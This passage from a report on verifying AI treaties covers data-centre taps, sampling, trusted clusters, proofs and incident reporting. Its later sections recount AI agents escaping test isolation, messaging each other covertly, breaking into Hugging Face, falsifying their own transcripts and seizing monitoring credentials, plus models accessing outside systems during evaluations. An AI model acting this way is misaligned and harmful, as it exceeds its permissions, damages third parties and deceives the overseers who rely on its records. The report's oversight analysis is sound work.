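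The verifier would also have to guard against results leaving through cables that bypass the tap, by radio or on drives that people carry out. Cankaya therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, which overlaps with what a security team already does. The tap would also help the security team because the company's own administrators couldn't quietly edit the record of outgoing data. But the operator would have to keep a large archive of everything its servers sent and received, which would be a target for theft.

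Training is harder to cover than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, with modest traffic entering and leaving the group. A large training run may fill a whole cluster, so the verifier would have to enclose the entire cluster or tap the much faster links inside it, perhaps recording only a random sample of their traffic. Cankaya lists other open questions, such as how to install and power the taps securely. The equipment for stripping hidden signals from the traffic exists only as a reprogrammed commercial switch, and a treaty would probably need a version with its functions fixed in hardware. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design is promising, but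 nobody has tested it against a capable opponent yet.

The power meters and current probes described earlier can provide a similar second record of how hard the chips worked. They raise similar fears of spying, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, published designs and take apart devices chosen at random to check them. If sensors and taps were used together, a cheating operator would have to deceive both consistently.

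### How many entries to check

Nobody can examine every entry, but a verifier can sample them at random, as inspectors do with nuclear material. Suppose that 0.1% of entries are false and that the verifier recognises each false entry it draws. The chance that 3,000 random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 95%

Again, the length of the log hardly affects the chance of detection. If the verifier draws a new sample of 3,000 each month and the operator keeps falsifying at the same rate, its chance of going undetected for three months is about 1 in 8,000.

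The result depends heavily on whether the verifier recognises the false entries it draws. If it recognises only half of them, its chance of detecting the cheating falls to 78%, and if it recognises one in ten, to 26%. The result also depends on the cheating being spread over many entries. A forbidden training run might affect thousands of them, but a stolen copy of the weights might affect only one in a million, and 3,000 random checks would then have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Random sampling therefore works well for a verifier but poorly for a security team, which has to screen every unusual access to the weights.

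The verifier also has to draw its sample from the taps' hashes rather than from the operator's log. An event that the operator never logged can't turn up in a sample of the log, but its traffic may turn up in a sample of the hashes. The timing of the sampling has to be unpredictable too. The US Clean Air Act let some places measure their air only once every six days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to show that the air in those places was significantly worse on the days between measurements.

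Sampling doesn't have to catch every violation to prevent most of them. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied opponents that cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Such an opponent is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

Suppose that cheating would gain an operator 10, in arbitrary units. With a 95% chance of detection, a penalty of 11 is enough to deter it. With a 26% chance, the penalty has to be about 39. Better instruments can therefore make up for weaker penalties, and vice versa. But if a state believed that a secret AI project would give it a decisive military advantage, there might be no realistic penalty large enough to deter it. The penalty also shrinks if the state can plausibly blame a mismatch on a technical fault.

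Cankaya argues that layered detection favours the verifier, because a covert cheat has to avoid every layer every time, while the verifier needs to succeed only once. But the operator can rehearse on a copy of the equipment until it is confident of avoiding detection. The verifier's best answer may be to keep the hashes and recheck old traffic with better software, so that a cheat also has to worry about future methods. This works only while the operator still has the content, which is another reason to avoid very short storage periods.

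Deterrence is less reliable against insiders. An employee who plans to flee to the country that recruited him may expect to escape punishment. Banerjee and Aarne list retraining, modification or decommissioning as the consequences for a misaligned AI agent, but nobody knows whether the threat of these would deter one. Against both kinds of insider, the operator has to rely more on controls that block theft, such as two-person approval and caps on outbound data, than on finding it in the log afterwards.

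## Letting outsiders check the record without taking secrets

Taps and commitments can fix what a record contains without revealing it. But to check a claim about the contents, someone has to examine at least some of them, and the operator will want to know what else that person could learn.

### What the logs would give away

Even the six-line extract in the first section would interest a competitor. In that invented example, the checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes. If the file held nothing but weights at two bytes each, the model would have about a trillion of them. Suppose the compute log also showed that the whole training run took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is

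Training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The competitor could therefore estimate that the operator had trained the model on about 52 trillion tokens. It could also use the times of restarts and checkpoints to track the run's progress and estimate when it would finish.

Telemetry can be just as revealing. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector classified both the type of job and the size of the model using only the chips' power use, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperatures. This would help a verifier test a declaration, but anyone else who obtained the readings could learn the same things.

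A thief would learn more from the weight-access log. The extract shows which hall to look in, which account can read the weights and which badge opens the door. The security team needs these details to investigate an alarm, so it can't leave them out. The operator has to protect the log almost as carefully as the weights.

Each additional reader of the log adds to the risk of a leak. For example, if every reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking it each year, the yearly risk would be 1% with one reader and nearly 10% with ten. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat the tension between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

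Hashing the entries does not hide them completely. Nobody can in practice work backwards from a hash, but a reader can guess the entry, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. If the reader knew everything in the 02:31 line except the four-digit badge number, a computer could try all 10,000 possibilities in an instant. Cankaya warns of the same problem with hashed network traffic in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), and proposes cutting the traffic into pieces in a way that leaves too many combinations to try. To protect log entries, the operator can add a long random number to each one before hashing it.

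### When checking means opening the file

An IAEA inspector who reads a plant's accounts learns how much plutonium it has and something about its design, and must keep both confidential, but reading the accounts doesn't give the inspector any plutonium. Similarly, a total of chip-hours shows how much computing a company did without giving away its model. Weights and prompts are different, because anyone who can read the whole weight file has the model, and reading a prompt reveals any customer secrets in it.

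Some claims can't be tested without using the operator's secrets. If the operator declares that an answer came from an approved model, someone has to run that model on the same prompt and see whether it gives the same answer.

AI verification differs in kind from civil nuclear accounting and is closer to warhead inspection, where a detailed measurement could reveal the weapon's design. Cankaya describes two systems built for this problem, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses the detector's readings on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. Warhead inspection is easier in one respect, because its tests apply a fixed check to a small set of readings, while an AI test may require running an enormous model and judging what somebody used it for.

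How much the verifier has to see also depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that under a cap on how much computing power a state may own, the verifier would need only a declaration of ownership and a search for undeclared chips, and wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing. Negotiators who want to protect secrets can therefore choose blunter rules, though these would also restrict harmless work.

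### Ways to reveal less

Six methods could limit what an outsider sees.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What it must trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Chip-hours or operations per period | The operator's sums, or its own meters | Usable now |
| Inspection on site | Whatever inspectors can read and remember | That the operator is showing them the real log | Usable now, if the operator lets inspectors in |
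| Random challenges to committed records | Whether the operator can produce the content behind a hash | The device that made the hash | Parts work in laboratory tests |
| Trusted cluster | An agreed answer, usually pass or fail | Its own computer in the cluster, and the guards | Design stage |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed program | The chip's supplier | On sale, but unsuitable between rivals |
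| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a stated calculation is correct | The mathematics, the software and the original commitments | Works slowly on medium-sized models |

Totals reveal the least, but Cankaya expects them to be too coarse for many rules that states might want. For example, an agreement might allow only approved models, or ban using AI for covert influence campaigns. A forbidden model can use the same number of chip-hours as an approved one, so the verifier would need evidence about individual jobs.

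Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's approach to on-site inspections. Inspectors would read the measuring devices' logs inside the building, under the owner's supervision, so the devices wouldn't have to transmit anything. This suits a power meter, whose readings an owner may not mind showing to a visitor, but it works poorly for prompts, because an inspector would learn the secret by reading them. It would also be too slow for Cankaya's proposed system, which would screen millions of jobs a day.

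Random challenges depend on devices that can hash network traffic as fast as it flows. In *Network Traffic Hashing* (2026), the engineering company Amodo Design reports tests on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. A single server with a 32-core processor kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with very small ones. A server on every link would also take up a lot of room, so the company plans to try smaller, purpose-built devices.

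The fastest methods in these tests depend on a secret key. In Cankaya's design, the operator has to recalculate the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else. The verifier would therefore have to share the key with the operator, which would weaken the key's protection against forgery. The one keyless method tested on live traffic kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. Hashing packets in groups could help, because that method works better on larger pieces of data.

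### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose the verifier, following the procedure in Cankaya's design, picks a hash at random from last Tuesday. The operator's manifest lists the traffic behind it as an approved model's answer to a customer.

The check runs on a trusted cluster in the operator's data centre, made up of three small groups of computers. The operator trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the last. The groups have different suppliers, hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all three. None has an ordinary network connection. The whole cluster might fit into three server racks.

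1. The verifier sends the hash into the cluster over a one-way link. There is a laser at the verifier's end and only a light sensor at the other, and the operator watches the line to make sure that nothing comes back.
2. The operator loads the prompt, the answer and the matching part of the manifest. It adds what the computers need to repeat the calculation: the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together.
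3. Each group pieces the traffic back together and checks it against the hash and the manifest.
4. Each group re-runs the job and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each group then tests the job against the rules. It checks whether the job was inference or training, whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answer served a forbidden purpose.
6. The groups compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the cluster unless they agree.
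7. The operator retransmits the verdict to strip out hidden signals, as it does with the tap's hashes, and both sides receive the same copy. If the job was in order, the verdict might consist only of the hash that the verifier sent in. If it wasn't, the verdict could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

A computer simple enough to trust is far too slow to re-run a job on a large model. Cankaya proposes that it send the inputs, but not the recorded answer, to a powerful machine that nobody needs to trust. If that machine were compromised and had the recorded answer, it could return it without doing the calculation. The simple computer then compares the machine's result with the recorded answer.

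Differences in rounding also make an exact match harder. Cankaya has written software that reproduces a chip's rounding on other hardware, and argues that operators could record the necessary details without losing much performance. Of those details, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment. The software is a proof of concept and is still inefficient.

The test for forbidden purposes is probably the least reliable part. A computer can look up whether a model is on a list, but deciding whether an answer helped with a banned project takes judgement. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors and points to *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which a language model reads private files and may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Restricting the answers protects the operator's secrets, but the answers could still be wrong, for example if someone hid instructions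 in the files to mislead the model.

The procedure can also stop early if the operator fails to produce matching content, the re-run gives a different answer, or the three groups disagree. A different answer may mean that the operator declared something false or that there was a technical fault. If the groups disagree, the cluster releases nothing, and the disagreement is a reason to investigate.

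A dishonest verifier could try to exploit that last possibility. Its computers have seen the operator's data and could leak it one bit at a time by disagreeing on purpose. Leaking a 2-terabyte weight file would take 16 trillion disagreements, but a 256-bit secret would take only 256. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. Baker and colleagues likewise prefer a yes-or-no output, warning that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data.

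Designers also disagree about where to put the cluster. Cankaya prefers one in every monitored data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted. But each cluster is another place where secrets might leak. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme with a mutually verified data centre for confidential calculations. A shared site would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send it their secrets.

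Neither arrangement is ready for use. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues list the building of trusted clusters as one of the field's open challenges, and expect that a state could get around technical verification until the field makes substantial progress on them.

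### Sealed chips and mathematical proofs

Confidential computing would remove the need for the separate cluster. The chip processes data in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read, and an attestation shows which program ran there. A verifier could ask the operator to run an agreed test on the weights, and would receive only the signed result. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips could eventually allow more precise checks than outside sensors do.

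Like any attestation, though, the result is only as trustworthy as the chip's supplier. The technology was still developing when Cankaya reviewed it in April 2026. Nvidia's Hopper chips lose speed when they encrypt data in transit, and only some of the newer Blackwell chips support a faster method. Cankaya expected that connecting many such chips without much loss of speed would require at least the next generation, Rubin.

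A zero-knowledge proof requires neither the trusted chip nor the shared cluster. It proves mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For instance, the operator could prove that a model with a certain hash produced a certain answer, without showing anyone the weights. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer.

The drawback is that the proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites an early system, ZKML, that took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one calculation by a model with 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens of text. At that speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day.

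That may be enough for a random sample. Cankaya imagines a site with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day and sets aside 100 chips for proofs, enough to produce about 11,000 a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule. But that could still be almost 5 million requests a day. The result would be reassuring if the rule banned running unapproved models on a large scale, but much less so if it banned a rare and dangerous use.

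These figures also assume a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model a hundred times as large, if the trend in zkLLM's results continues that far.

Another weakness is that the proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips usually calculate with rounded decimals, so the proven answer may differ slightly from the chip's. Most systems also require the operator to publish the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which may be secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture, but only for a kind of network best known for recognising images. Cankaya therefore keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan, to replace the trusted cluster if they become efficient enough.

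### Encryption that also shuts out the verifier

In 2026, about 40 researchers and representatives of companies, think tanks and other organisations met in Berkeley, California, for a workshop on verifying AI treaties, initiated by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that they found a possible conflict between verification and Security Level 5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for encrypting the data that travels between chips, so that a spy who reaches a cable learns nothing. This encryption could also prevent a verifier from reading the data through a tap on the cable.

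The tap can easily hash encrypted traffic, but when the verifier challenges a hash, someone has to decrypt the content or prove what it contained.

In a note on network taps published after the workshop, Cankaya plays down the problem for now. Most of the computing power behind advanced AI still ran on unencrypted internal networks in April 2026. Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips didn't encrypt the links between them, although Nvidia was moving in that direction. An operator could leave the tapped links unencrypted, but would then give up some of the protection that level 5 is meant to provide.

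If the server holds the encryption keys, the operator can save them and decrypt the traffic later. This is probably the easiest solution for an ordinary data centre. It wouldn't work with confidential computing, which deliberately hides the keys from the operator, and the draft standard also calls for chips to keep their keys where the surrounding computer can't reach them. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* mentions key escrow, in which somebody else holds a copy of the keys, but doesn't work out the details. A store of such keys would be an obvious target for spies. A tap could also decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again as it passes, but it would then handle all the traffic unencrypted and become a target itself.

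Cankaya also argues that taps, like confidential computing, can guard against a data-centre owner who secretly copies customers' data, because the taps record everything that leaves. But level 5 is meant to prevent such theft, and a tap only records it.

A newer proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026), allows traffic to stay encrypted. All traffic passes through the verifier's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier later picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. Either party could repeat the calculation in an enclosure that the other controls, or the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

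Better predictions leave less room for hidden messages. In information theory, an output that the calculation gives a probability p leaves −log2(p) bits unexplained. If the calculation gave every token a probability of 99%, about 0.0145 bits per token would remain. For a site with 100,000 chips producing 100 million tokens a second, which is Cankaya's estimate for full use, that would be about 1.45 megabits a second. By Cankaya's figures, smuggling out the results of hidden work equal to 0.1% of the site's output would take at least 1.6 megabits a second, so this check would barely prevent it. The results of hidden work a tenth that size could still get out.

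The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results. The operator would also need the keys to link the encrypted data to the calculation, so chips that hide their keys even from the operator would have to be designed to support this kind of check.

How much the conflict matters depends on where the taps are. On links to the outside world, the operator normally controls the point where encryption ends and can decrypt the traffic itself. Taps on these links can cover most inference, and Cankaya estimates that they would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Checking a large training run may require taps on the internal links that level 5 would encrypt. Those taps are harder to build and would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost. Security and verification therefore conflict most over training, and the conflict would be easier to resolve before chip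 designers have fixed where the encryption keys will be held.

### How long to keep prompts and training data

The operator can answer a challenge only while it still has the content or can reproduce it. Repeating a training job requires the training data, and repeating inference requires the customers' prompts. Developers have reasons to keep training data, such as training on it again or looking for faults. They have less reason to keep prompts, and keeping them may conflict with data-protection law and promises to customers.

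Baker and colleagues set out five ways to reduce this problem, which an agreement could combine. Two are the short storage period and the random sample described earlier. A third is to exempt customers who own only small amounts of data and accept their word that the data complies. A large violation would then need an impractical number of accomplices, as long as identity checks on a sample showed that the small customers were genuine. The exemption would still leave a gap in compute accounting, because small customers might not notice if the operator served them a somewhat smaller model than it declared, which would free chip-hours for something else.

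Larger organisations could store their own data and hand it over when the verifier asks. That would keep it out of the operator's archive, although the verifier would depend on many more record-keepers. The operator could also encrypt the data and store it in a guarded building, or in the customer's own country. This would protect the data from thieves and foreign governments, but customers who want it deleted would still object.

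Letting the operator pick the random sample would be risky. For example, if the rule were to keep every item whose hash fell within a certain range, the operator could make tiny changes to an image until its hash fell where the operator wanted. The verifier shouldn't pick while the jobs are still running either, because the operator might then treat the chosen ones differently.

Sampling would greatly shrink the archive. If each of the 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example took up 10 kilobytes, storing them all would require 170 terabytes a day, while storing 11,000 of them would require 110 megabytes. But if one of the 11,000 turned out to be false, the operator would already have deleted nearly all the requests around it, so investigators couldn't examine them. The verifier would also have little old traffic to recheck when better software became available.

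An operator can avoid part of this conflict by keeping some records longer than others. The compute and weight-access logs contain no prompts, so the operator could keep them for years in case the security team discovers an old theft. It could delete the prompts much sooner, provided the agreement sets a deadline for challenges and the operator keeps the prompts until then.

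## Investigating a discrepancy and telling outsiders

In a hypothetical case, an operator declares that a training job on 50,000 chips will use 28.8 million chip-hours in a month, but its usage ledger records 36 million. At 40% utilisation and a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the extra 7.2 million chip-hours would be enough for about 10^25 FLOP, the training compute threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

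The excess may simply be work lost to interruptions. In the first section's invented example, training resumed at 02:14 from a checkpoint saved at 01:30, so the job lost 44 minutes of work. On 50,000 chips, each interruption like that would waste about 37,000 chip-hours. If interruptions came as often as Meta reported for Llama 3 405B, there would be about 233 in a month, wasting 8.5 million chip-hours, which is more than the whole excess.

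But an employee or an AI agent could also have run private work under the job's name, or the managers could have hidden a second training run in it. The ledger would show 36 million chip-hours in all three cases.

### Two responses to the same alarm

The security team has to find out within minutes whether somebody is still misusing the chips. It checks the job's owner, code and outgoing data, and disables suspicious credentials. It tells as few people as possible, because the culprit may be a colleague or an agent that can read the company's messages. Then it repairs the weakness, which may mean wiping the affected machines.

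The verifier wants to be told about the discrepancy, to have the evidence preserved, and to get an explanation it can test without relying on the operator's security team.

Company security and outside verification can conflict during an investigation. Notifying the verifier could warn the thief, especially if the verifier is a rival state and the thief works for it. Wiping a machine to remove an intruder may also destroy the evidence. The security team can close a case once the danger has passed, even without learning who was responsible, but the verifier still needs to know whether the managers were involved. A cheating operator could also justify secrecy and quick repairs with the same reasons an honest operator would give.

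Disclosure in stages could resolve much of this. The times in this example are only illustrative.

| Time since the alarm | What the security team does | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Cuts off access, and copies logs and disks before repairing anything | The usual hourly commitment, which now also covers the copies |
| Three days | Looks for the culprit | The size of the discrepancy, without names |
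| One month | Repairs and tests the system | An explanation, with supporting entries for a trusted cluster to check |
| Later, if doubts remain | Answers questions | Wider access to the evidence, under agreed rules |

The first stage works because a hash looks the same whether or not there has been an alarm. The operator adds a hash of the copied evidence to its log, and the next commitment prevents later changes to it without revealing that an investigation has begun. If the verifier's own meters later show the excess, the operator can prove that it found and recorded the problem before anyone asked.

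The operator might still need more than three days to catch a suspect. An agreement could allow an extension, but someone other than the operator should approve it. Otherwise, the operator could keep an investigation open to put off an inconvenient disclosure.

### Fault, theft or violation

Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of establishing the cause of a discrepancy. States that can blame a malfunction are harder to deter, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

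Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and then agreeing on increasing levels of disclosure that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft leaves open how to conduct the investigation, which is partly a political question.

The malicious party can also be an insider acting against the operator. A cheating operator would therefore have an incentive to blame a thief or a misbehaving AI agent, and the incidents of 2026 have made blaming an agent quite believable.

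Some evidence can help distinguish the explanations. If restarts caused the excess, the storage system should show a checkpoint read for each one, and the verifier can add up the lost hours. An insider will often leave the operator's records inconsistent with one another, because few insiders control all of them. If management is cheating, the operator's records may agree with one another and conflict only with the verifier's meters. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a thorough insider may make the records consistent and a careless management team may not.

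An agreement could also require the operator to account for the chip-hours and to surrender or delete any model produced with them, regardless of who started the job. The finding would then matter less, because the operator's intent would affect only the penalty.

### Agreeing the steps in advance

States have negotiated over ambiguous signals before. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

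For AI, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond to ambiguous evidence in increasingly forceful steps, starting with a request for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. That request might resolve many discrepancies, for example if the operator could show that restarts caused them.

If not, the verifier could concentrate on the suspicious job, sampling it more often and assigning more analysts. A small sample might be enough. In the illustrative job, the excess makes up a fifth of the recorded chip-hours. If all of it were hidden work, a random sample of 14 chip-hours would have a 96% chance of including some. If the verifier recognised hidden work only half the time, it would need to sample 30 chip-hours for the same chance of detecting it. Baker and colleagues add that operators would have a reason to keep careful records, to avoid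 these investigations.

The next step would be to relax confidentiality. Tests could report more than a pass or a fail, and people could start reading the operator's declarations. The operator's employees would read them first, but eventually the verifier might read the operator's code, ending that code's confidentiality.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, idling 50,000 chips would cost $2.4 million a day. The shutdown would stop a violation on declared chips but not on hidden ones.

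Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't build up a large violation from many small ambiguous ones. An honest operator with unreliable equipment would sometimes be penalized too, which is another reason to measure normal fault rates first.

Someone also has to start the investigation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. They report that states have historically not demanded formal challenge inspections of suspects backed by a great power. They therefore propose that a large enough anomaly in the monitoring data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to make an accusation.

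They leave the difficult choice of trigger to later work. The illustrative job exceeded its declaration by 25%, so a trigger at 20% would send inspectors to an honest operator with unreliable chips. But a trigger at 50% would let up to 14.4 million undeclared chip-hours pass without inspection, enough for two runs of 10^25 FLOP.

Whatever the trigger, the steps must be quick enough to leave time to act. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. He wants a rapid challenge process, and wants states to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond. Responses could start with closer inspection and escalate to suspending access to each other's markets.

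### One break-in, two sets of records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how much its staff had noticed beforehand.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
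| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised server offline, preserves its storage and revokes credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |
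| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and connects the two cases |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack and informed the police, it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch that day to ask about the breach, unaware of its part in it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the two companies made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

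OpenAI's response on July 5 was sensible for a security team. The company contained the problem, kept the evidence and had safeguards in place within two days. But the incident managers did not realise how significant the messages between agents were, and new trouble began on July 8, the day after the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Having to explain the July 5 incident to an outsider might have delayed the restart, although an outsider could have missed the danger too.

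OpenAI then released information in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions at a press event on July 23 because the company was still investigating. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) updated its first notice to say that it was working with outside investigators. The full technical report followed on August 26. That is reasonably fast for such a complicated incident, but OpenAI alone decided what to release and when.

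### What the outside investigators could see

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the agents' main message board, which had more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

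METR could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems itself, although OpenAI gave it more data when it asked. The transcripts didn't show the time of each action, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI had chosen the period to examine, which ended on July 13. These limits excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

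METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

METR's check for missing records could be useful to a verifier. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI later supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. A missing transcript would leave messages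 on the board without an identifiable author, so each record helped to test the other, although both came from OpenAI.

The agents had also tried to falsify the records. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small experiments. It found no sign that agents had erased earlier entries, but couldn't rule it out. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI made METR's copy on July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A security team and a verifier would both want a copy of the log that the agents couldn't reach.

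Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. METR found that the model often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse its own logs after two of Anthropic's models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. A verifier with a right to see a log may therefore also need an AI model that can analyse it and has no connection to those under investigation.

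METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They still stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry wouldn't face this pressure because it wouldn't need an invitation.

### Evidence that nobody had read

Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

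The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified affected organisations on July 27 but had not yet reached one of them when it told the public on July 30. The oldest incident had therefore gone unreported for about three months or more. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything themselves.

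The transcripts already contained the evidence, but only six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed were involved in the incidents. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six, so operators need to search their records for specific warning signs as well as sampling them.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' goals match what their developers intend). That may be right, but it is the company's own judgement. Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that an in-depth analysis was still under way.

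The delay was also long in a case involving a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The access happened on June 18 and was discovered in August. The government received notice on September 10, 84 days after the access.

These delays matter for how lawmakers write reporting deadlines. If a deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely reads its logs can go for months without having to report anything. Requiring companies to search their logs at fixed intervals would partly fix this.

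### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that this duty may not have covered most of the July attack, because the duty applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report that model's part.

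The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, already uses staged disclosure. Under the version published in July 2025, signatories should send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They should also keep a register of where they store unreleased weights and monitor access to those weights. This comes close to requiring a weight-access log, but the company keeps the log and regulators normally see only reports. The Act allows the European Commission to request further information, which could include log entries, when it assesses compliance.

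California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report a theft that had caused no visible harm. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't require them to hand over logs or hire an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

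Investigators with legal powers can demand the underlying records. The Next Web reports that 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face attack, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Such orders can cover raw logs, but only if the company still has them when the order arrives.

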